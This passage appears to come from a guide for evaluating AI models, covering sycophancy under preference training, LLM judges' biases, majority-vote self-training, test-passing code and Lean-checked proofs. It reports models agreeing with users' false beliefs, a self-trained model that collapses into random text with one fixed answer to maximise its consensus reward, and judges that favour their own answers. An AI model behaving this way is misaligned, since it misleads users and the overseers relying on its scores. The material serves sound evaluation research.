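Before training the chat models, Han and colleagues checked whether their reward model could predict users' behaviour. They used it to score ten earlier versions' answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with the change in hearts when Meta had tried each version on users. The correlation was 0.95, but the same reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses. An offline score can therefore predict approval almost perfectly and still be a poor measure of accuracy. The correlation might also be weaker for a version trained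 to earn hearts, since none of those ten was. Han and colleagues recommend using the score in release decisions only alongside separate checks, including one for factuality.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove under what conditions training on a reward makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. Let *x* be a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and *y* a response. *A*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the response agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The reward model gives the response a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The number β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward high scores and away from its starting behaviour.

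In the idealised form of RLHF that they analyse, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by a weight, e^(β*r*), and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For agreement, their first theorem becomes

P(agree after training) − P(agree before) = Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) ÷ E[e^(β*r*)]

Here E is the average over the starting model's responses, and Cov is the covariance. Training increases agreement when the covariance is positive, which means agreeing responses have a higher average weight than correcting ones, and reduces agreement when it is negative.

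Suppose the shopkeeper writes that the 20 percent discount will bring the price back to £50. The starting model agrees in 30 percent of its replies and gives the correct price of £48 in the other 70 percent. Raters who compare the two replies choose £50 two times out of three, so the odds in its favour are 2 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the formula most often used to train reward models, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of these odds. With β = 1, a reply of £50 therefore gets twice the weight of a reply of £48, and we can set the weights to 2 and 1:

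- The average weight is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3.
- The covariance is the average of *A* times the weight, minus the product of their averages: 0.3 × 2 − 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.21.
- Agreement rises by 0.21 ÷ 1.3, or about 16 points, from 30 to 46 percent.

If the raters had preferred £48 by the same odds, training would have cut agreement to 18 percent. Training of this kind does most damage on questions where the starting model's answers already vary. If the starting model had agreed just 1 percent of the time, the raters' preference for £50 would have raised agreement only to about 2 percent.

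When training is weak, an evaluator can predict whether agreement will rise or fall by comparing the average scores of agreeing and correcting replies. Strong training can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 4. Agreeing replies average 0.4. Weak training (β = 0.1) lowers agreement slightly, from 30 to 29 percent. Under strong training (β = 1), the charming reply gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55, and agreement rises to 50 percent. A company that finds no increase in agreement after a little training therefore can't assume that more of the same training is safe.

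Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Generating more candidate responses and keeping the one with the highest score made a model agree more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

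These results support the theorem's prediction, but the proof assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks. The theorem also doesn't imply that RLHF always makes models more sycophantic, since RLHF makes them less so if raters reliably prefer corrections.

### Where sycophancy originates

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training in practice. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Their three tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and how often it flatters and indulges a user who asks for advice.

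In nine comparisons, covering three model families on three tests, preference training raised the sycophancy score in four, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After fine-tuning on example answers but before preference training, each model already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. The results also varied within a single model, Tülu 3, where preference training reduced the rate of abandoning correct answers from 50.9 to 45.1 percent but increased agreement with users' opinions from 84.8 to 92.0 percent.

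The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final stage of training with verifiable rewards. Automatically checking a model's answers in some subjects evidently doesn't prevent it from becoming more agreeable in others.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for the causes of sycophancy in their fine-tuning data. But more advanced models, already trained on preferences, wrote a sizable part of that data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the open models learned to agree by imitating those models. The models they tested are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

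The theorem and these measurements are compatible. The theorem predicts the change from the starting model, which may already be sycophantic. If rewards favour agreement on only about a third of prompts, average sycophancy across a test could easily rise or fall. The difference in sycophancy between versions matters more to an evaluator than where the sycophancy came from. A company that has never trained on its users' votes may still have made its model more agreeable, so the evaluator has to test for it.

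### Whether users prefer flattery

Experiments give conflicting results on whether users prefer agreeable answers, partly because they compare different things. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that user approval always misleads in the same direction.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and then read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated replies that took their side 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chat and one of the imagined-dispute experiments, such replies made them 13 percent more likely to say they would use the model again. They also left participants more convinced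 that they were right and less willing to make amends.

These experiments compared supportive replies with disapproving ones. In the live chats, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies for approval. Their results show that people prefer a chatbot that supports them to one that condemns them. Because the supportive chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, the results don't show whether people want more support than an ordinary chatbot gives.

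Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether people want more sycophancy. They had 1,510 people make decisions such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or how much tax somebody owes. Participants first said which way they leaned. Some then talked to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and others talked to the same chatbot with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 percent of its arguments favoured the participant's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77 percent.

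Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. They didn't know which version they had used, and the researchers gave a random 1 percent of them the chatbot they had asked for, so the choice could have real consequences. All three differences are tiny, and the last could fairly easily be due to chance. Still, the results show no sign of the demand for extra flattery that a company might expect from Cheng and colleagues' findings.

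A third experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did include a neutral chatbot. Its 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6 percent of the time, when a third would be expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice had given the most useful advice.

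These findings are consistent if people value support in personal conversations but gain nothing from extra support when making a practical decision. Nobody has tested this directly by offering responses ranging from condemnation to heavy flattery on both kinds of topic. Until someone does, an evaluator can't correct an approval rate by subtracting a fixed bonus for flattery, because a more agreeable version may get more approval in a companionship app and slightly less in a tax adviser. An evaluator also can't treat a flat approval rate as evidence that agreeableness hasn't increased.

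### Public preference leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank models from many companies by preference votes. On the best known, which began as Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The operators use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores. Hiding the names prevents voters from favouring a company they like, but voters usually judge answers to their own questions and don't have to check whether those answers are correct.

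Voters also tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. The operators introduced a correction for this in 2024 and made it the default for their main text ranking in 2025. It adds differences in length and in the use of headings, lists and bold type to the Bradley–Terry formula, estimates how much each affects the vote, and removes that effect from the models' scores. Suppose a model with longer answers wins 60 percent of its votes against another. If the extra length alone would win 55 percent of votes between equally good models, the correction reduces the first model's expected share from 60 to about 55 percent.

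The correction works only for features that the operators measure. A false argument can be as short and plain as a true one, so a model like version B could keep its advantage. The correction can also go too far. If an answer is longer because it includes a necessary warning, the formula may count the advantage it gains from that better content as style.

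## Checking measures that come from models

A company can also score a model without asking people, using the outputs of that model or another. These scores are cheap enough to produce for every answer. The table lists five of them, starting with the one that depends most on the model being evaluated.

| Measure | What it can show | How a wrong answer can score well |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | Which answers to check first, if its confident answers are right more often | The model is confident in a mistake |
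| Majority vote over its own answers | How consistent the model is | It makes the same mistake most of the time |
| Judge from the same family | Slips that the judge would not make | The judge would make the same mistake |
| Judge from another family | Mistakes peculiar to the first family | Both families learned the same mistake |
| Judge with a reference answer | Whether the answer matches the reference | The reference is wrong, or the judge overrides it |

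### A model's own confidence

An evaluator can measure a language model's confidence in an answer by calculating the probability the model assigned to the text or by asking the model how likely the answer is to be right. If the model is calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, so its average confidence matches its accuracy. The evaluator needs verified answers to check calibration, and has to repeat the check for each version because a new version may be more confident without being more accurate.

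Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters judge whether passages were relevant to a search query, and compared the verdicts with those of human assessors. In yes-or-no judgments, every model's average confidence was above 95 percent for both right and wrong verdicts. On a four-level scale, Gemma's confidence averaged 98.7 percent when it correctly marked a passage as relevant and 98.9 percent when it did so wrongly.

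Other systems' confidence is more useful. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. On six of seven tests with graded scales, the models' low confidence helped identify wrong verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch could establish this only because people had already labelled the material.

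### Majority votes over a model's own answers

An evaluator can ask a model the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears. Suppose a model prices a coat at £50 in 60 of 100 attempts and at £48, the correct price, in the other 40. If a new version says £50 in 95 attempts, it has become more consistent but less accurate.

On many kinds of problems, a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, so some developers use it as a training signal when they have no correct answers. Their experiments are useful to evaluators because researchers can track consensus and accuracy side by side.

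Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. At each training step, the model answered each of 16 problems 32 times and received a reward for every answer that matched the majority answer to that problem. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model with rewards for correct answers, then tested both on competition problems that were not in the training data.

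With two of the three training sets, the self-trained model did about as well as the one trained on correct answers. The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. On it, the two models improved together at first, but after about 400 to 600 steps the self-trained model's accuracy peaked and then collapsed, while its consensus reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the problem, so its answers to each problem nearly always matched. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that a smaller Qwen model answered 0 to every problem and earned the full majority reward.

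A company that tracked only the consensus reward would have seen its best results just as the model stopped solving problems. A small set of problems with known answers is enough to catch this. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, and that they could locate the peak with 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 170. They also avoided the collapse in their runs by training on the easiest third of the problems, or by taking the majority answers from a fixed, earlier copy of the model.

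### Why training on majority answers can work at first

Consensus contains no information about which answer is correct, so the early gains need explaining. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. Training only on the coat question would therefore raise the share of £50 answers from 60 percent toward 100 percent.

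Developers train on many questions at once, however, and each update changes the whole model. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that at the usual batch sizes, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest. If the wrong majorities push the model in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel out, while the effects of the right ones add up.

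Wilson and colleagues took correct labels for one model's answers and flipped about 20 percent of them. They then compared the resulting update with the update from correct labels, using a cosine that is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. When they flipped labels at random, the estimated cosine stayed at 1.01, which is 1 within the margin of error. When they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right, the cosine fell to 0.29. With about 30 percent of labels flipped by this rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

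Majority votes on mathematics problems behaved like the random flips, because the model's mistakes were mostly specific to single problems. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to do worse where many questions involve the same misconception. A habit of agreeing with users would presumably also make it do worse, because it would push the answers to many questions in one direction.

Consensus and accuracy can also separate without a collapse. When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority answers, the gap between its consensus reward and its accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points. The gap stayed at 9 to 10 points when they trained the model on correct answers. After 20 steps they tested both models on 500 new problems, with 64 attempts at each:

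| | Before training | Trained on majority answers | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 74.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Gain in accuracy of a single attempt | – | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |

Training on majority answers mainly taught the model to give, on its first attempt, the answer it would have reached by voting. These were short runs with one model, and results vary between models. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models improved on mathematics and science when trained on such substitute rewards, but Llama models improved only if they had first been fine-tuned on worked reasoning. In the runs that failed, the training reward reached its maximum early, so a very rapid rise in reward is a reason for suspicion.

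Researchers have proposed safeguards such as TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. But as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

### Judges without a reference answer

A separate judge depends less on the model under evaluation, but it can recognise a mistake only if it can tell what the right answer is. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, with a worked answer to each. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from an older benchmark, had six models answer all 200, and collected three human verdicts on each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges.

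In one task, a judge saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What GPT-4o had as a reference | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
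| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o was a poor judge of responses to questions it could not answer itself. Writing its own answer first made it worse on those questions, because it then compared both responses with its own wrong answer. This is a serious problem when comparing two versions of a strong model, because they will probably differ most on hard questions that a judge of similar ability may also get wrong.

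The judges also favored their own answers, a bias called self-preference. On average, they passed wrong answers more often when they had written them. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference answer or used one it had written itself. A company that uses an old version of its model to judge the new one may get a milder form of this bias, because the two versions usually share much of their training.

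Judges without a reference are often too lenient. In the yes-or-no judgments that Yu and colleagues collected, the models rated 19 to 45 percent of passages higher than the human assessors did, and only 2 to 11 percent lower. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), who also found that judges gave too much credit to wrong answers when they had no reference. But an evaluator can't assume leniency, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that on six of seven graded tests, one of the decision models and all three ordinary language models they used as judges gave lower ratings than people did.

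### Judges from other companies

Using a judge from another company avoids self-preference in the narrow sense, but it doesn't avoid mistakes that both companies' models make. Rao and Callison-Burch gave 5,003 items from seven public benchmarks to Jev, one of the decision models, and to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They then looked at the mistakes Jev was most confident about. On these items, the other judges repeated Jev's answer in 96.0 percent of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the mistakes.

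On all seven graded tests, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The labels may partly explain this, because many items called for ratings of quality, and the human raters may have followed conventions that nobody had explained to the judges. Even so, an evaluator learns much less from agreement among four judges from four companies than from agreement among four independent experts.

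A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can rank them in reverse. The judge in the earlier example gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and passes only answers that match its own. Suppose it grades two models on yes-or-no questions. Model C gets the same 800 right and 50 more, and model D gets the same 800 right and 100 more. The judge fails the extra correct answers because it got those questions wrong, so it passes 950 of C's answers and only 900 of D's. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that this reversal happens whenever the models are right on every question the judge gets right.

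Real models don't overlap so neatly, but the effect also occurs in practice. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. The judge answered 79 percent of the questions correctly itself, but its ranking of the models was still far from the true one.

Companies often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with experts. But a judge that agrees on 90 percent of answers could still overstate one model's accuracy by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Without further information, it can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 20 points, and competing versions usually differ by a few points at most.

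### Judges with a reference answer

Giving the judge a correct answer helps more than choosing a stronger judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could grade better with expert references than GPT-4o could without them.

The reference needs to be correct. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall agreement with experts was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.61 with a reference written by GPT-4o and checked by people, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 when people deliberately introduced a mistake into the reference. A model can therefore draft the references if a person checks them. The check is necessary because 15 of the 40 references in the older benchmark, all written by GPT-4, contained a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

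A judge may also fail to follow a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges short factual questions and replaced some of the correct references with false ones. The judges were told to grade against the reference, so they should have passed answers that matched the false reference and failed the true answer. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5 percent of answers as instructed when the references were correct, but only 49.8 percent, about chance, when false references were picked at random from other questions. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent.

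The problem almost disappeared when the false reference matched the answer the judge would have given anyway, so the judges could do the task. Larger models were not reliably better, and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

A correct reference conflicts with the judge's own answer only on questions the judge would get wrong, which are the questions where it most needs a reference. If the reference is £48 and the judge would have answered £50, the judge may pass an answer of £50. Krumdick and colleagues found a much smaller problem: expert references raised GPT-4o's agreement to 0.83 on questions it had answered wrongly. The difference may be because their references included full reasoning, while many of those in Lee and colleagues' test were absurd. An evaluator can check how a particular judge behaves by swapping a few dozen references and seeing whether the verdicts change.

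A correct reference can also be too narrow. Feng and colleagues had people look up the facts behind 400 answers to trivia questions, then compared the results with the scores of three judges that had seen only a list of accepted answers. On average, the judges withheld 16 to 20 percent of the credit that correct answers deserved and gave wrong answers 3 to 7 percent of full credit. Many of the correct answers they marked down were missing from the list. A new version of a model that words its answers differently could therefore lose points without becoming less accurate.

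Mistakes of this kind can reverse a decision. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues compared rules for deciding, from a model's confidence, whether to accept its answer. They chose rules using labels from exact text matching, which had marked 42 percent of the correct test answers as wrong. The chosen rules looked better than the model's raw confidence by those labels, but worse by human labels. At one threshold, they accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. On a fresh set of questions, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

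### Correcting a judge with verified labels

Supporters of model judges can reply that a judge doesn't have to be accurate if the evaluator has measured its mistakes. The evaluator needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If *t* is the true share of right answers, the earlier formula for approval gives the judge's pass rate as

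observed = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain *t* gives

observed = (1 − specificity) + *t* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for *t* gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is Rogan and Gladen's correction again, with the false approval rate written as 1 − specificity.

Suppose a judge has a measured sensitivity of 0.95 and a measured specificity of 0.60, and it passes 80 percent of a model's answers. The true share of correct answers is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 0.40 ÷ 0.55, which is 72.7 percent.

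The company then trains a new version that, like version B, is no more accurate but writes more convincing wrong answers. The judge now fails only half of those wrong answers, so its specificity is 0.50. It passes 0.727 × 0.95 + 0.273 × 0.50 of all answers, or 82.7 percent. If the evaluator still uses the old specificity, the correction gives (0.827 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ 0.55, or 77.7 percent, and the new version appears to have gained five points of accuracy even though its accuracy hasn't changed. With the new specificity, the formula gives 0.327 ÷ 0.45, or the correct 72.7 percent.

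The correction has made the error worse, because dividing the 2.7-point rise in the judge's raw pass rate by 0.55 turned it into a rise of about five points. The evaluator therefore has to recalibrate the judge for every version by having experts label a random sample of that version's answers.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on legal questions about statutes, gives a real example of a model used as a judge. People accepted 72.0 percent of GPT-4o's answers, but the judge passed only 62.1 percent because it failed many correct answers for being too vague. Its sensitivity was 0.85 and its specificity was 0.97, and using these in the formula corrects the 62.1 percent to 72.0. The judge agreed with people on 88.3 percent of the answers, but that figure does not show that its pass rate was off by about ten points, or in which direction.

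Recalibration is unreliable when the evaluator has few labels. If experts check 50 answers from a model that is right 72.7 percent of the time, only about 14 will be wrong. An estimate of specificity from 14 answers is typically off by about 13 points, which is more than the 10-point difference between 0.50 and 0.60 that caused the false gain.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise by estimating accuracy and the judge's error rates together, and keeping the error rates within a range that the labelled answers make plausible. This can introduce some bias, but in the paper's tests it lowered the average squared error by up to about 9 percent. Dividing the answers into groups by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered it by up to about 30 percent.

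### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine a few expert labels with many verdicts from a judge is prediction-powered inference. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, only how far its pass rate is from the experts'. The estimate is

accuracy = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

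Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers from the more convincing version and passes 82.7 percent. Experts check another 500 answers, chosen at random, and find 365 of them right, or 73 percent. The judge passes 415 of the same 500, or 83 percent, so its pass rate is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from 82.7 percent gives an estimated accuracy of 72.7 percent.

The result is unbiased no matter how the judge's mistakes have changed, because the 500 labelled answers come from the version under evaluation. An evaluator who reuses the adjustment from an earlier version loses this protection. The judge's score for the old version was 7.3 points too high, and subtracting 7.3 from 82.7 would give the new version 75.4 percent, a false gain of 2.7 points.

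If a judge's verdicts have little to do with the experts', including them adds noise, and the evaluator would do better to use the 500 expert labels alone. Statisticians therefore mix the two estimates:

final estimate = λ × (prediction-powered estimate) + (1 − λ) × (experts' pass rate)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts', and is 0 if the two are unrelated. With the best weight, the judge never makes the estimate less precise on average, but it may not make it much more precise. In the example, the judge agrees with the experts on 83 percent of answers, yet the 500 labels and the judge together are only about as informative as 680 labels without a judge.

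### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, no unbiased method of combining the judge's verdicts with expert labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In that case, an evaluator who would need 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, even if the judge grades millions of answers.

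A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 100 of its answers. At best, the judge catches all 100 of the model's wrong answers, and its 100 mistakes are all right answers that it marked wrong. Half of the 200 answers it marks wrong are then right, and the evaluator still needs experts to identify which ones. In this case, the judge reduces the number of labels needed from 1,000 to about 560.

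A judge can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so the factor is then at most two. In their experiments, the reduction was usually smaller, and it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

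The theorem covers right-or-wrong scores and methods that use no information about a question except the verdicts. It also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. A judge with a reference answer has an easier task, so it can be more accurate than the model it grades. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time, and a judge with references gives the correct verdict on 97 percent of both its right and its wrong answers. Without the judge, it would take up to about seven times as many expert labels to estimate the model's accuracy equally precisely.

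That saving is smaller than it looks, because someone has to write and verify a reference for every question the judge grades. But a company can reuse the references for each new version of the model, whereas an expert's verdict on one version's answer is of little use once the next version answers differently.

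## Choosing an independent source of truth

An evaluator can rule out many candidate sources of verified answers by asking whether a model's score could rise just because the model became more pleasing or convincing.

Version B in the earlier example was more convincing than the old version but no more accurate, so an independent measure would give the two the same score, apart from sampling noise. The approval rate is not independent, because it is higher for Version B.

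If it isn't obvious whether a measure is independent, the evaluator can test it by rewriting a hundred wrong outputs in a warmer, more confident tone, with neater arguments but the same conclusions. If the rewritten outputs score higher, the measure isn't independent.

Independence isn't enough to make a measure useful. Scoring each answer by coin toss would also give B and the old version about the same score. So the evaluator also has to ask what a source leaves unchecked.

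### Program tests

A program test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. If the shopkeeper asks for a function that applies a discount, a test can call it with £60 and 20 percent and check that it returns £48. The test is independent because its result doesn't depend on how confidently the model introduced the code. Skilled people need a long time to write good tests, but a company can then run them cheaply on code from every new version of the model.

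Code can pass its tests and still be wrong because the tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. A function that always takes off £12 would return £48 for the £60 coat but charge £88 for a £100 coat that should cost £80. Code that works can still be unusable if it duplicates something the project already has, ignores the project's conventions, or breaks another part of the program.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes that AI models had written for 95 of these problems. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years before.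 They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so their decisions depended partly on taste. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34 percent into 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

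Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem. The mix varied between models, which matters when comparing versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed without properly fixing the problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which the tests did not measure.

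The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models. Each model also got only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

Tests can also be too strict. In benchmarks built from open-source projects, the tests often come from the change a human developer originally made. OpenAI has pointed out that such tests may check details of that change and so fail other correct solutions. METR found little sign of this in its sample. When maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

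An evaluator can deal with both kinds of error by asking maintainers to read a random sample of each version's passes and failures. The evaluator should still run the tests, because a maintainer may approve plausible code with a bug that appears only when it runs. Code that passes both the tests and a blind review is much more likely to be right than code that passes only one.

### Formal proofs

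In mathematics, a computer can check a whole argument as well as its result. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to verify every step. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof, however elegant it looks. The model under evaluation can write the Lean code, because Lean still checks it.

Formally verifying a mathematics paper used to take experts a very long time. The mathematician Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now makes it practical for mathematicians to verify their own papers, and links to instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model.

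Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. Suppose the price of a £50 coat rises 20 percent to £60, and a model proves in Lean that some discount will restore the original price. The statement is true, since a discount of one sixth, about 16.7 percent, brings the price back to £50. But a shopkeeper who took the proof as support for a 20 percent discount would wrongly price the coat at £48.

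Xena, a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example of a subtly wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because it refers to the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any attempt to prove it. A true statement that is weaker than the claimed theorem is more dangerous to an evaluator, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

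OpenAI's release of mathematics papers in October 2026 contained many such mismatches. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and it withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

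Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A sign error is the kind of mistake Lean catches, but the withdrawals are weak evidence for this. If OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts at random, there would have been about a 17 percent chance that none had Lean code (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55), and these three shared a single error. The better reason to trust a checked proof is that Lean has verified each step.

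Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said it did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. An evaluator who counted every theorem with Lean code as verified would get 290, but at most about 252 had code for the main result.

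A mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell quickly whether a statement is the right one, but this takes much longer when Mathlib, Lean's main library, lacks the necessary definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside the library, and a mistake in a definition could change what the statement means. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena reports that checking that it compiled required borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug in the part that guarantees its proofs, so evaluators should keep it up to date.

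An evaluator comparing two versions of a model can write the formal statements in advance and ask each version only for the proofs. If the model writes its own statement, someone has to judge whether it matches the original question, and a persuasive explanation could influence that judgement. The measure would then no longer be fully independent.

### Questions that later events answer

An evaluator can ask a model how likely something is to happen, then wait to see whether it does. If a shopkeeper asks whether the wholesale price of wool will rise by March, pleasing the shopkeeper will not improve the forecast's score. The evaluator needs to write down in advance what counts as a rise, so that nobody can be persuaded later to score the forecast generously.

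Forecasts lose their independence if they can influence the events they predict. A persuasive model could predict that the shopkeeper will hold another sale in the spring, and then convince them to hold one.

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average score is better.

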